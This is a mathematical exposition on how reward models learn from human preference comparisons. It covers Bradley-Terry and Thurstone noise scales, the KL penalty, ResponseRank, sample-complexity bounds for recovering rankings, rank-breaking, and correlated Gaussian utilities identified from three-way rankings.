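If the noise has scale $s$, raters choose A over B with probability $\sigma((\mu_A - \mu_B)/s)$. A reward model fitted to their choices recovers $(\mu_A - \mu_B)/s$, the utility gap in units of the noise scale. Sun and colleagues calculate that annotators label a random pair correctly 67.5% of the time when the utilities of responses to a prompt are Gaussian with a standard deviation equal to the noise scale. This accuracy stays the same if both double, so we cannot tell from the data whether careless raters judged very different responses or careful raters judged similar ones.

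The unit affects the next stage of training. Developers usually maximise the reward minus a penalty for moving away from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which is typically the language model before reinforcement learning:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x, y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy's output probabilities have moved from the reference, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving. If every reward is $c$ times as large, the objective becomes

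$$c\,\mathbb{E}[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL} = c\left(\mathbb{E}[r] - \frac{\beta}{c}\,\mathrm{KL}\right).$$

The factor $c$ outside the brackets does not change which policy is best, so multiplying the reward by $c$ has the same effect as dividing the penalty coefficient by $c$. The best policy itself, which Calandriello and colleagues give in closed form, is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$. For two responses this means

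$$\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)} \times \exp\left(\frac{r_A - r_B}{\beta}\right).$$

The Bradley-Terry reward gap between A and B is the logarithm of the odds that raters choose A over B, so the best policy's odds of producing A over B are the reference model's odds multiplied by the raters' odds to the power $1/\beta$. If the reference model produces A and B equally often and raters choose A 76% of the time, the best policy at $\beta = 1$ also produces A 76% of the time. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.5 raises this share to 91%, as does doubling every reward while keeping $\beta = 1$.

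A developer who hires more careful raters, whose judgments are half as noisy, will therefore get a reward model with gaps twice as large. The same $\beta$ then lets the policy move further from the reference, although nobody's values have changed. The developer can correct this by doubling $\beta$, but only if the noise has fallen by the same factor on every prompt.

Direct preference optimization skips the separate reward model but still has the same problem. *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) describes the method as training an implicit reward, $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, under the original Bradley-Terry model. This formula fixes the constant for each prompt by convention, but the reward is still measured in units of the noise scale.

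### Consistency and strength

In a simple example, two prompts each have a better and a worse response whose true utilities differ by 2. The Gaussian noise on each response has a standard deviation of 1 on the easy prompt and 2 on the hard one, perhaps because the hard prompt's responses are long and difficult to judge. Raters choose the better response 92.1% of the time on the easy prompt and 76.0% on the hard one. A Gaussian reward model that assumes a standard deviation of 1 on both prompts would fit utility gaps of 2 and 1. Bradley-Terry would fit 2.46 and 1.15, a similar ratio. With the penalty at $\beta = 0.5$ and a reference model that gives both responses equal probability, the policy trained on the Bradley-Terry scores would produce the better response 99.3% of the time on the easy prompt and 91.0% on the hard one.

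The fitted reward gap measures how consistently people choose one response over another, which matches the strength of their preference only if the noise is the same for every comparison. Suppose 99% of raters prefer an answer without a typo to the same answer with one. On a prompt about a medicine, 60% prefer the answer with the correct dose, because most raters cannot check it. Bradley-Terry fits a gap of 4.6 for the typo and 0.4 for the dose, although nearly all the raters would say the dose mattered more if they knew the facts.

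Utility can be coherently defined as whatever explains choice frequencies, and under that definition 4.6 and 0.4 are the right numbers. But training on average reward treats a larger gap as more important, and the definition gives no reason to do that.

The training data for reward models rarely include choice frequencies, since each pair typically gets one judgment. A fitted gap of 1.15 therefore corresponds to an estimate of how often raters would choose the higher-scoring response, based on comparisons of similar texts.

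One way to measure the strength of a preference is to ask the annotator. For Llama 2, Meta subtracted a margin $m$ from the score difference inside the loss, with a larger margin where the annotator had reported a clearer preference. With a margin of 3, a pair whose preferred response scores 3 higher incurs the same loss as a tied pair would without a margin. Meta removed the term for Llama 3 after finding that it helped less at larger scale.

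### Ranking the comparisons by strength

ResponseRank, the method of Kaufmann and colleagues, uses extra signals to put comparisons in order of strength. One candidate signal is response time, since people often decide faster when they have a clear preference. Annotators also differ in speed, so the method compares times only within groups, such as the judgments of a single annotator. It sorts each group from fastest to slowest and adds an artificial item with a fixed score of 0 at the bottom. Training then maximises the Plackett-Luce probability of this ranking, with each comparison's score equal to its fitted utility gap. For two comparisons, with gap $s_1$ for the faster one and $s_2$ for the slower one, the probability is

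$$\frac{e^{s_1}}{e^{s_1} + e^{s_2} + 1} \times \frac{e^{s_2}}{e^{s_2} + 1}.$$

If the gaps are 1.7 and 0.5, the probability is 42%. Swapping them lowers it to 17%, so training pushes the faster comparison to have the larger gap. Including the item with score 0 also pushes both gaps to be positive, meaning that each chosen response scores above the rejected one. For a group with a single comparison, the probability is $e^{s}/(e^{s}+1)$, as in the ordinary Bradley-Terry model.

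The team first tested the method on simulated data with known utilities, using 50 training comparisons per run and 100 runs. They measured the correlation between the true and fitted sizes of the utility gaps, ignoring which item was ahead. When choices followed Bradley-Terry, the correlation rose from 0.53 for the standard loss to 0.68 for ResponseRank, and accuracy on new pairs rose from 76.9% to 80.8%. With a noisier model of response times from psychology, the correlation rose only from 0.50 to 0.56. The standard loss recovered some information about strength in these tests, but the simulations gave every pair the same amount of choice noise, and this is the condition under which consistency and strength agree.

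The test on real preferences used MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 response pairs with four annotations each, from 227 annotators. The team trained reward models from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, drawing one of the four annotations per pair as the label. They scored the models on RewardBench 2, a separate benchmark for reward models, and averaged the results over 30 runs.

| Loss | Strength signal | RewardBench 2 score |
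|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | none | 52.6 |
| ResponseRank | agreement among the four annotators | 55.6 |
| ResponseRank | "slight" or "clear", as the annotator stated | 53.2 |
| ResponseRank | random order | 47.7 |
| ResponseRank | response time | 47.2 |

Response time did no better than a random order, and both did worse than using no signal. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that the recorded times were a poor measure because they included time annotators spent on further ratings and written justifications. The times also depended heavily on text length, and their correlation with agreement was only −0.05. The gain from stated strength was too small to distinguish from chance.

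Agreement improved the score by 3 points, and a reward model trained with it needed about 30% fewer pairs to match the final Bradley-Terry score. This comparison favours ResponseRank somewhat, since the agreement signal uses four annotations per pair and the baseline used only one. Using the agreement scores as target probabilities in the Bradley-Terry loss added only half a point, so the ranking method seems to use the information better. But agreement mostly measures how consistently different people choose the same response, so the study's best result comes from measuring consistency more accurately and provides little evidence about strength as a separate quantity.

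Even a perfect signal leaves some things unidentified. Kaufmann and colleagues cite a 1955 theorem of Suppes and Winet, by which an ordering of utility gaps can determine utilities only up to a constant and a unit, given a rich enough set of items. If raters compare poems only with poems and code only with code, the data still give no basis for comparing a poem's score with a program's. Because the method groups data by annotator, it also never ranks one person's preference as stronger than another's. A fast choice may mean only that the judgment was easy, as it would be for the typo.

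### When the right order is enough

Sun and colleagues question whether a reward model needs accurate gaps between scores. In their view, it is meant to identify good responses, so it only has to put responses in the right order, a property they call order consistency. Any strictly increasing transformation of the true utility has this property, and they argue that Bradley-Terry is one of many ways to achieve it.

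Their alternative ignores the pairing and trains an ordinary classifier to predict whether a response was chosen or rejected. The classifier's log-odds of "chosen" are the reward. They compared the two approaches in more than 12,000 runs, with six base models, two datasets and a reward model in place of human annotators. The classifiers generally selected better responses. Bradley-Terry did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong, but human annotations are usually noisier than that.

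The theory behind the argument makes the strong assumption that the chance of a correct label depends only on the true utility gap. This fails when some responses are noisier than others. A response with a higher mean can then lose more comparisons, as the previous section showed, and both methods can get the order wrong. The formal guarantee also applies only to a reward model that agrees with more than 85% of the annotations. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people matched their own earlier choices 68% of the time. If their choices on the two occasions were independent, even a perfect reward model could agree with at most 80% of them.

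Getting the order of the rewards right is enough for picking the best of several samples. If three responses have true utilities of 3, 2 and 0, a reward model that scores them 10, 2 and 0 picks the same response. Sun and colleagues evaluated every reward model by using it to choose the best of 500 responses, because training a separate policy for each of the 12,000 set-ups would have taken too much compute. Their experiments therefore do not test whether order is enough for reinforcement learning.

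A reward model that ranks responses correctly is generally not enough, because reinforcement learning maximises an average. Suppose three responses are worth 3, 2 and 0, and the reward model scores them 10, 2 and 0, which preserves their order. One policy always produces the response worth 2, while another produces the response worth 3 60% of the time and the response worth 0 otherwise. The true averages are 2 and 1.8, so the steady policy is better, but the average scores are 2 and 6, so training would favour the erratic one. Developers face this trade-off whenever a change, such as a more confident style, improves most answers and makes the others worse.

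The KL penalty makes the policy depend on the size of reward gaps, even when it could treat every prompt separately. In the example of the typo and the dose, the reward model ranks the two versions correctly on both prompts. With $\beta = 0.5$ and a reference model that produces both versions equally often, the best policy avoids the typo 99.99% of the time but gives the correct dose only 69% of the time. Picking the higher-scoring version would give the correct dose every time. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.1 raises the figure for the dose to 98%, but it also makes every other gap in the reward model, including the mistaken ones, influence the policy five times as strongly.

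## How many comparisons or rankings recover utilities and their order

Recovering the distances between the utilities of a set of responses takes more data than recovering their order. The amount needed depends mainly on how close the utilities are.

### One pair

Suppose the utilities of two responses have independent Gaussian noise with variance 1. Raters choose the better response 76.0% of the time if the mean utilities differ by 1, and 52.8% of the time if they differ by 0.1. After $n$ comparisons, the observed share has a standard error of about $1/(2\sqrt{n})$, and the usual test requires it to be at least 1.96 standard errors from 50%. The expected share is that far from 50% after about 15 comparisons for the larger gap and about 1,200 for the smaller one, but with that many comparisons the observed share will fall short about half the time. An 80% chance of detecting the difference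 requires 27 comparisons for the larger gap and 2,470 for the smaller one.

A gap one tenth as large needs roughly a hundred times as many comparisons. Near zero, $\Phi$ is almost a straight line, so for a small gap $\Delta$ and noise of variance $\sigma^2$ on each response,

$$P(\text{better response wins}) \approx \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\Delta}{2\sqrt{\pi}\,\sigma}.$$

Setting the excess over one half equal to $1.96/(2\sqrt{n})$ gives

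$$n \approx 1.96^2\,\pi\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2} \approx 12\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}.$$

Under this inverse-square law, halving the gap quadruples the number of comparisons. For a gap of 1, the formula gives 12 instead of 15 because the link function has started to flatten. Gumbel noise of the same variance changes only the constant, from 12 to 9.3.

### Ranking a whole set

*Learning a Ranking from Human Feedback in Log-Concave Random Utility Models*, by Alovisetti, Mussi and Metelli, extends the law to $k$ items that a person ranks repeatedly. The noise must be independent, have the same distribution for every item, and be log-concave, meaning the logarithm of its density is concave. Gaussian, Gumbel, logistic and uniform noise all qualify.

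A ranking is $\varepsilon$-accurate if every pair it puts in the wrong order has utilities less than $\varepsilon$ apart. With utilities of 2, 1.95 and 0 and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, an $\varepsilon$-accurate ranking may swap the first two items but must put the third last. Kendall's tau, a common measure of the distance between rankings, counts every swap of neighbours equally. The algorithm must return an $\varepsilon$-accurate ranking with probability at least $1-\delta$, and its sample complexity is the average number of rankings it collects before it stops.

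The algorithm for full rankings needs $\varepsilon$, $\delta$ and an upper bound $V$ on the noise variance, but not the shape of the noise. It works as follows.

1. Compute $\eta = \min\!\big(\tfrac{2}{3}, \tfrac{\varepsilon}{\sqrt{6V}}\big)$. For any log-concave noise with variance at most $V$, an item that is better by $\varepsilon$ or more finishes ahead with probability at least $\tfrac12 + \tfrac{\eta}{2}$.
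2. Collect a ranking of all $k$ items. For each pair, update the share of rankings in which $i$ finished above $j$.
3. Compute a margin of error for each pair, $\sqrt{2vL/n} + 7L/(3(n-1))$. Here $v$ is the sample variance of the pair's results and $L = \log(4/\delta_n)$, with $\delta_n = 6\delta/(k(k-1)\pi^2 n^2)$.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until every margin is below $\eta/4$.
5. Draw an arrow from $i$ to $j$ if $i$ finished above $j$ in more than $\tfrac12 + \tfrac{\eta}{4}$ of the rankings.
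6. Return any order that agrees with all the arrows. If the arrows form a cycle, return an arbitrary order.

$\delta_n$ shrinks as $n$ grows because the algorithm checks its margins after every ranking, and each check adds a chance of error. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every margin holds at every check. Every arrow then points the right way, since an observed share above $\tfrac12 + \tfrac{\eta}{4}$ with an error below $\tfrac{\eta}{4}$ means a true probability above one half. Any pair that differs by $\varepsilon$ or more also gets an arrow, because its true probability is at least $\tfrac12 + \tfrac{\eta}{2}$. Only pairs closer than $\varepsilon$ can lack an arrow, and the criterion accepts either order for them.

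For three items with means 2, 1 and 0, unit-variance Gaussian noise, $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the stopping rule takes about 1,600 rankings. If the items are 0.1 apart and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, it takes about 160,000, consistent with the inverse-square law. Both numbers are far larger than necessary. In the first case, the majority order of each pair among just 13 rankings would give the right result at least 96% of the time. The algorithm uses more rankings because it doesn't know the gaps or the noise distribution, and because its proof relies on loose constants.

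We cannot estimate $V$ from rankings, because rankings do not determine the unit in which utility is measured. Setting $V = 1$ means measuring $\varepsilon$ in standard deviations of the noise.

In the worst case, the number of rankings needed is at most of order $V/\varepsilon^2$ times a logarithmic factor, which grows with $V/\varepsilon^2$, $k$ and $1/\delta$. The number of items affects the bound only through this factor, because each ranking compares every pair at once. However, ranking 50 items takes a person much more work than ranking five.

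Alovisetti and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can improve on $V/\varepsilon^2$ by more than logarithmic factors. They consider two cases, one where item 1 has utility $\varepsilon$ and one where item 2 does, with all other items at utility 0. An algorithm must tell these cases apart, and each ranking gives only a little evidence about which is true.

Their proof uses Gumbel noise, so it does not by itself show that Gaussian noise is equally hard. To get a bound for Gaussian noise, suppose the rater wrote down the utilities themselves instead of only their order. With noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the KL divergence between the two situations would be $\varepsilon^2/\sigma^2$ per judgment. The utilities determine the order, so the divergence from rankings alone is at most this large. By the same reasoning as in the Gumbel proof, any algorithm then needs at least $(\sigma^2/\varepsilon^2)\log(1/(3\delta))$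 rankings on average, which is about 190 for $\varepsilon = 0.1$, $\sigma = 1$ and $\delta = 0.05$.

Choosing comparisons adaptively avoids wasting effort on easy items, but the number needed still grows with the inverse square of the utility gaps. Goldberger and Rudi (2026), in *Optimal Top-k Identification from Pairwise Comparisons*, report an algorithm by Ren and colleagues (2020) that finds the best few items by choosing each pair in light of earlier results. The number of comparisons it needs grows, up to logarithms, as $\sum_i 1/\Delta_i^2$, where $\Delta_i$ measures how far item $i$ is from the cut-off. Ren and colleagues proved a nearly matching lower bound for unit-variance Gaussian noise. Suppose a developer wants the best of ten responses, and the utilities are 1, 0.9 and eight zeros. The sum is 208, of which the top two contribute 200. Giving all ten the same effort as the top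 two would raise the sum to 1,000.

Goldberger and Rudi go further and match the best possible constant as the permitted error probability goes to zero. Their theorem covers Bradley-Terry choices, and Gaussian noise when the rater reports a numerical difference. It does not cover Thurstone's model when the rater reports only a choice, because the log-odds of that choice are not a linear function of the utility difference.

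### When raters name only a winner

If each judgment reports only the top item, the rate of Alovisetti and colleagues becomes

$$\frac{V}{P_{\min}\,\varepsilon^2}$$

up to logarithms, where $P_{\min}$ is the winning probability of the item that wins least often. They prove a lower bound of the same form.

Their algorithm for this case sorts the items by how often each one wins. With independent, identically distributed noise, an item with a higher mean always has a higher winning probability, so the order is right in the long run. But to order two items that both win rarely, the algorithm must estimate their winning probabilities to within a small fraction of their size. The standard error of a winning share $P$ over $n$ reports is $\sqrt{P(1-P)/n}$, so a relative error of $r$ takes about $(1-P)/(Pr^2)$ reports, which grows as $1/P$ for small $P$.

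Suppose a good response has a mean utility of 3 and two poor ones have means of 0.1 and 0, all with unit Gaussian noise. Every full ranking compares the two poor responses, so about 1,200 rankings are enough to tell them apart. In winner-only data, the poor responses come first in 1.9% and 1.5% of judgments, and telling them apart takes about 12,000 judgments. The difference would be larger if these rare wins were not more informative than direct comparisons. When a poor response wins, it is the better of the two 54.8% of the time, whereas the better one wins 52.8% of direct comparisons. Under Plackett-Luce, a rare win is no more informative than a direct comparison, because the odds between two items do not depend on the third. With Gumbel noise of the same variance, which gives the Plackett-Luce model, winner-only data take 23 times as many judgments as full rankings.

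Saha and Gopalan showed in 2019 that about $k/\varepsilon^2$ winner reports are enough for Plackett-Luce, whatever the smallest winning probability. Alovisetti and colleagues attribute the disagreement to how error is measured. Saha and Gopalan measured errors in the strengths $v = e^u$, and the strengths of two very poor items are both close to zero, so swapping them adds almost no error. Which criterion is better depends on the use. A developer who will only pick the best response can ignore the order of the bad ones, but reinforcement learning also uses the scores of poor responses.

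### Estimating the utilities themselves

*Minimax-optimal Inference from Partial Rankings* (Hajek, Oh and Xu, 2014) gives a lower bound on the error in estimated utilities when $m$ people each rank $k$ of $n$ items. The bound applies to every Thurstone model with independent noise from one known distribution. Its proof uses a hypothetical observer who sees the noisy utilities instead of their order. Even this observer can only average them, so the squared error for an item falls no faster than one over the number of times people rank it. For Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, the average squared error is at least roughly $\sigma^2/(2d)$ when each item appears in $d$ rankings. A typical error of $0.1\sigma$ therefore requires at least about 50 appearances per item. For 1,000 items in rankings of five, that means at least about 10,000 rankings.

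Their upper bounds hold only for Plackett-Luce. If each person ranks a random set of items, the average squared error becomes small when the total number of item appearances across all rankings is proportional to $n\log n$. The lower bound shows that at least a constant multiple of $n$ is necessary.

The choice of pairs also matters. The comparisons form a graph, with a line between two items whenever someone has ranked both. If the graph splits into two disconnected parts, no amount of data places one part relative to the other, and the error grows as the connections between parts become weaker. With a fixed number of comparisons among ten items of nearly equal utility, a developer could compare each item only with the next, in a chain, or spread the comparisons evenly over all 45 pairs. Both designs estimate the gap between neighbours equally well. But in the chain, the estimated gap between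 the two end items accumulates the errors of nine links, so its variance is nine times as large as in the even design. Vojnović and Yun credit Shah and colleagues (2016) with extending this kind of analysis to pairwise comparisons under Thurstone models in general.

Vojnović and Yun themselves give an explicit sufficient number for pairwise comparisons, including Gaussian ones. If every pair meets equally often, a mean squared error of $\varepsilon^2$ needs no more than

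$$\frac{4D^2}{\varepsilon^2}\,n(\log n + 2)$$

comparisons, where $D$ depends on the link function and the range of the utilities. For Gaussian noise of variance 1 and utilities between −1 and 1, $D$ is about 10.5. With 100 items and a typical error of 0.1, the formula gives 29 million comparisons. Standard large-sample theory puts the number at about 16,000 if the items are close in utility. The bound is useful for showing how the requirement grows with the number of items, but nobody should use it to budget for annotators.

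All these results concern mean utilities under independent noise; covariances between utilities need bounds of their own, which come in a later section.

### Splitting a ranking into pairs

Rank-breaking, which splits each ranking into pairs, does not distort the pairwise results when the rankings are complete. The order of items B and C depends only on their two utilities, so B ranks above C with the same probability as in a direct comparison. With unlimited data, a model fitted to all the pairs therefore recovers the correct mean utilities, provided its link function is correct.

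Treating the pairs as independent still overstates the evidence, since A's win over C is certain once A has beaten B and B has beaten C. For $k$ items of equal utility, an item's number of wins in one ranking is equally likely to be anything from 0 to $k-1$. Its variance is $(k^2-1)/12$, which is $(k+1)/3$ times the $(k-1)/4$ that $k-1$ independent comparisons would give. For rankings of nine responses, the largest that OpenAI used for InstructGPT, this factor is 3.3. The 36 pairs in such a ranking carry about as much information as 11 independent ones, and error bars that assume independence would be too short by a factor of 1.8.

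The next table shows how many independent pairwise comparisons are equivalent to one judgment when the items have nearly equal utilities. The figures for naming the best item come from Vojnović and Yun's formulas, and those for the full Plackett-Luce likelihood come from the error limit of Hajek and colleagues.

| Items shown | Best only, Plackett-Luce | Best only, Gaussian | Ranking split into all pairs | Ranking, full Plackett-Luce likelihood |
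|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 2.7 | 5.0 | 5.4 |
| 9 | 1.8 | 3.9 | 10.8 | 12.3 |

Asking for the best of nine items instead of the best of two adds little information, particularly under Plackett-Luce, where the gain never exceeds a factor of two. A full ranking adds far more, and splitting it into pairs loses only about an eighth of the information even with nine items. *Learning from Comparisons and Choices* (2017) likewise found that splitting complete rankings into pairs gives error bounds similar to those of the full estimator.

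An analyst who wants independent pairs can choose pairs that share no item before looking at the ranking. A ranking of four items gives two such pairs. Hajek and colleagues prove that this method also achieves the best rate up to a logarithmic factor. In their simulations with 1,024 items, however, splitting complete rankings into such pairs raised the squared error about fourfold when all items had equal utility and about sixfold when their utilities were spread out.

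Rank-breaking can give wrong utility estimates when the reports are incomplete. Suppose items A, B and C have mean utilities 2, 1 and 0 with unit Gaussian noise, and raters name only the best. Each report gives two pairs, the winner over each loser, so B and C are paired only when one of them is named best. B wins 82.6% of those pairs, but would win only 76.0% of direct comparisons with C. Taken alone, the 82.6% share implies a utility gap of 1.33 instead of 1, and more data would not correct the error. Under Plackett-Luce, the share would match direct comparisons because of the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Vojnović and Yun prove that winner-based splitting is consistent under that model, meaning that its estimates converge on the true utilities.

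Under Plackett-Luce, the same problem arises when raters name only the worst of three items. Suppose A beats B and B beats C 76.0% of the time each in direct comparisons. B is then ahead of C in 76.8% of the recorded pairs of B and C. *Data-driven Rank Breaking for Efficient Rank Aggregation* (2016) warns that splitting partial orders into all available pairs and weighting them equally leaves an error that does not vanish with infinite data.

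The weights that give consistent estimates depend on the noise. According to *Composite Marginal Likelihood Methods for Random Utility Models* (2018), if the noise is symmetric, as Gaussian noise is, the only consistent way to break complete rankings into pairs is to weight all pairs equally. Under Plackett-Luce, an analyst may also compare the item in each position with all the items below it and weight the positions differently. *Computational and Statistical Tradeoffs in Learning to Rank* (2016) states that general random utility models have no consistent rank-breaking at all. But splitting complete rankings equally into all their pairs is consistent, because those pairs follow the model's pairwise probabilities, so the statement presumably concerns partial orders or other ways of splitting.

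### Learning from features

None of these counts applies directly to most reward models, because people judge almost every response only once, so the model has to learn from features that responses share. Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik (2024), in *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries*, analyse the simplest version of this problem, in which utility is a weighted sum of $m$ known features, with non-negative weights that add up to 1. One goal is to predict which of two new responses has the higher utility, and a harder one is to recover the weights.

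Without noise, about $(m + \log(1/\delta))/\varepsilon$ comparisons are enough to predict all but a fraction $\varepsilon$ of new pairs correctly. Recovering the weights, however, can be impossible with any amount of data. Suppose the features are accuracy and brevity, and in every pair one answer is both more accurate and shorter. Every rater picks that answer, whether they put 90% of the weight on accuracy or 90% on brevity. The comparisons therefore can't determine the weights, although they are enough to predict further pairs of this kind perfectly.

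With noise, repeated choices reveal the size of the utility difference, which depends on the rater's weights, whereas a noiseless choice reveals only its sign. Suppose one answer is ahead by 0.8 on accuracy and by 0.2 on brevity. The utility difference is 0.74 for the first rater and 0.26 for the second. With unit Gaussian noise on each answer, the first rater chooses that answer 70.0% of the time and the second 57.3%.

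But this information comes as much from the assumed link function as from the rater. If the first rater's noise had twice the standard deviation, the share would drop to 60.3%, close to the share for a rater who cares mostly about brevity. Pairs with a different mix of accuracy and brevity could distinguish the noisier rater from the one who cares mostly about brevity, provided the noise is equally large on every pair.

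Noiseless comparisons can also recover the weights if they force a trade-off. A researcher could ask whether a rater prefers a more accurate answer or a shorter one, then adjust the accuracy and length after each reply, as in a binary search. Ge and colleagues show that about $m\log(\sqrt{m}/\varepsilon)$ well-chosen questions locate the weights to within $\varepsilon$. If the replies are noisy, their algorithm repeats each question and takes the majority answer. They conclude that this needs far fewer comparisons than learning from randomly drawn pairs under Bradley-Terry noise. This does not follow from their bound, which is proportional to $1/(F(\varepsilon/\sqrt{m-1}) - \tfrac12)^2$. For small $\varepsilon$ that expression grows as $m/\varepsilon^2$, an inverse-square rate no better than the one for random pairs.

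For random pairs, the error in the weights shrinks as $\sqrt{m/n}$. Zhu and colleagues proved this for Bradley-Terry, and Ge and colleagues extended it to other noise, including Gaussian noise when the utility differences are bounded. The guarantee is weak in directions where the compared responses hardly differ. For example, if more accurate answers tend to be longer, and the differences in accuracy and length have a correlation of 0.95, separating the two weights takes about ten times as many comparisons as it would without the correlation.

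Ge and colleagues also show that, with Gaussian or logistic noise and no restriction on which pairs appear, the number of comparisons needed for prediction can grow exponentially in $1/\varepsilon$. The proof uses nearly tied pairs and counts a wrong answer on such a pair as a full error, though it would not be penalized under the criterion of Alovisetti and colleagues. When the features are spread out enough that near-ties are uncommon, Ge and colleagues give an efficient algorithm.

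Like separate utilities, the estimated weights can grow without bound, which happens when some set of weights puts the chosen response ahead in every recorded pair. In *Error Bounds for Statistical Estimators in BTL Model*, Li and Xu (2026) calculate how many answers a given questionnaire needs to make this unlikely under Bradley-Terry. With fewer answers, they note, the size of the estimate depends mainly on the penalty or prior that keeps it finite. A reward model could easily have this problem. If its last layer turns 4,096 features into a score, and it trains on fewer than 4,096 pairs with linearly independent feature differences, there are always weights that fit every choice. The size of the reward gaps then depends on the developer's penalty and on when training stops, as well as on the raters' choices.

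Language data violate several of these theorems' assumptions. Training the network changes the features, so they are not fixed in advance, and a response's utility need not be linear in any short list of properties. The binary search requires a researcher to write a response with exactly specified features, which Ge and colleagues acknowledge is difficult for text. The noise differs between easy and hard prompts and between raters, but the theorems assume the same noise distribution for every pair. The guarantees for random pairs also assume that new pairs come from the same distribution as the training pairs. Reinforcement learning changes that distribution by training the language model to write responses that score higher than the ones people compared.

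## Correlated Gaussian utilities: what pairs leave open and three-way rankings settle

Suppose raters compare three answers to a question about how to learn the guitar. A and B are long practice plans with nearly the same content, and C is a short list of tips. All three have the same mean utility, so raters split 50-50 on every pair. If the utilities were independent and equally variable, each answer would come first in a third of three-way rankings. But a rater who likes one practice plan will probably like the other. In the extreme case where A and B always have the same utility, C comes first in half of the rankings, and A or B comes first in the other half.

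A correlation between A and B means that when a rater attaches an unusually high utility to A, the same rater tends to attach an unusually high utility to B. If every utility has variance 1, A and B have correlation $\rho$, and C is independent of both, the chance that C comes first is

$$\frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{2\pi}\arcsin\!\left(\frac{1+\rho}{2}\right).$$

| Correlation of A and B | Each pair | C comes first | Of those who prefer A to C, share who also prefer B to C |
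|---|---|---|---|
| −0.8 | 50-50 | 26.6% | 53% |
| 0 | 50-50 | 33.3% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 50-50 | 38.5% | 77% |
| 0.8 | 50-50 | 42.8% | 86% |
| 1 | 50-50 | 50.0% | 100% |

The last column matters to a developer who wants to adapt to individual users. At a correlation of 0.8, one choice of A over C is good evidence that the user would also choose B over C. A Plackett-Luce model with equal utilities gives the figures in the second row whatever the true correlation, because it satisfies the independence of irrelevant alternatives. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) proves that pairwise probabilities never reveal the correlations, but that the probabilities of three-way rankings do, up to a choice of convention.

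### Symmetries and conventions

Let the utilities $X_1, \dots, X_n$ of $n$ items be jointly normal, with mean vector $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$. Rankings do not determine the zero point or the unit of utility, and the zero point may even vary at random from one judgment to the next. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues remove this freedom by subtracting the average utility within each judgment and then rescaling, which gives

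$$\sum_i \mu_i = 0, \qquad \Sigma\mathbf{1} = 0, \qquad \mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma) = n.$$

The middle condition requires each row of the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ to sum to zero, and the last requires the variances to add up to $n$. The matrix is also assumed to have rank $n-1$, which rules out exact copies but allows near-copies.

These conventions change the correlations between utilities. If three answers have independent utilities with equal variances, their normalised correlations are all −0.5, because the utilities now sum to zero and when one is high the other two must be low on average. In the example with $\rho = 0.8$, the normalised correlation is 0.36 between A and B and −0.82 between C and either plan. A negative normalised correlation therefore doesn't show that people who like one answer dislike the other.

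### Why pairs are not enough

After normalisation, the means have $n-1$ free parameters. The covariance matrix has $n(n+1)/2$ distinct entries, of which the row conditions remove $n$ and the scale removes one. The total is

$$(n-1) + \frac{n(n-1)}{2} - 1 = \frac{n(n-1)}{2} + n - 2.$$

There are only $n(n-1)/2$ pairwise probabilities, so the model has $n-2$ more parameters than probabilities. With three items it has four parameters for three probabilities, and with ten items it has 53 for 45.

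A count like this suggests a problem without proving one. The proof uses the fact that each pair reveals a single ratio,

$$z_{ij} = \frac{\mu_i - \mu_j}{s_{ij}},$$

where $s_{ij}$ is the standard deviation of $X_i - X_j$. If all the means differ, we can hold two of them fixed, move the other $n-2$ slightly, and recompute every spread as $s_{ij} = (\mu_i - \mu_j)/z_{ij}$. The pairwise probabilities stay exactly the same. As long as the moves are small, some valid covariance matrix has the new spreads. The $n-2$ means that we can move freely account for the $n-2$ surplus parameters.

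The two models in the next table give the same probabilities for every pairwise comparison. Model 1 is the running example from earlier sections, with independent unit-variance noise. Model 2 raises B's mean from 1 to 1.3 and offsets the change with a larger variance for B and a strong correlation between A and B.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Means of A, B, C | 2, 1, 0 | 2, 1.3, 0 |
| Variances of A, B, C | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 2.38, 1 |
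| Correlation of A and B | 0 | 0.78 |
| A over B | 76.0% | 76.0% |
| B over C | 76.0% | 76.0% |
| A over C | 92.1% | 92.1% |
| A comes first of three | 72.9% | 69.4% |
| B comes first of three | 22.4% | 23.3% |
| C comes first of three | 4.7% | 7.3% |

The models also differ in B's mean utility, which lies halfway between those of A and C under Model 1 and nearly two-thirds of the way up under Model 2. Ignoring correlation can therefore distort the mean utilities as well as the predictions for larger sets.

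The argument is different, and easier, when two items have equal means. Their ratio is then zero and the pair splits 50-50 for every value of $s_{ij}$, so we can change that spread while leaving all the others alone. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues combine these cases to prove that, for three or more items and every $\mu$ and $\Sigma$, infinitely many other normalised models have the same pairwise probabilities.

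Pairwise data can still rule out particular models. If A beats B and B beats C 76% of the time each, the equal-variance Thurstone model implies that A beats C 92.1% of the time. If A beat C only 80% of the time in a large dataset, the developer could reject that model. But the developer could not determine from these pairwise data which model should replace it, since both correlated utilities and independent utilities with very unequal variances can produce all three percentages.

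### From rankings to angles

The positive theorem concerns three-way observations, and the abstract of *Learning Correlated Reward Models* describes these as best-of-three data. The proof needs slightly more, because it starts from the probabilities of full rankings. To obtain these from winners, it also uses pairwise probabilities:

$$P(i, j, k) = P(j \text{ over } k) - P(j \text{ comes first}).$$

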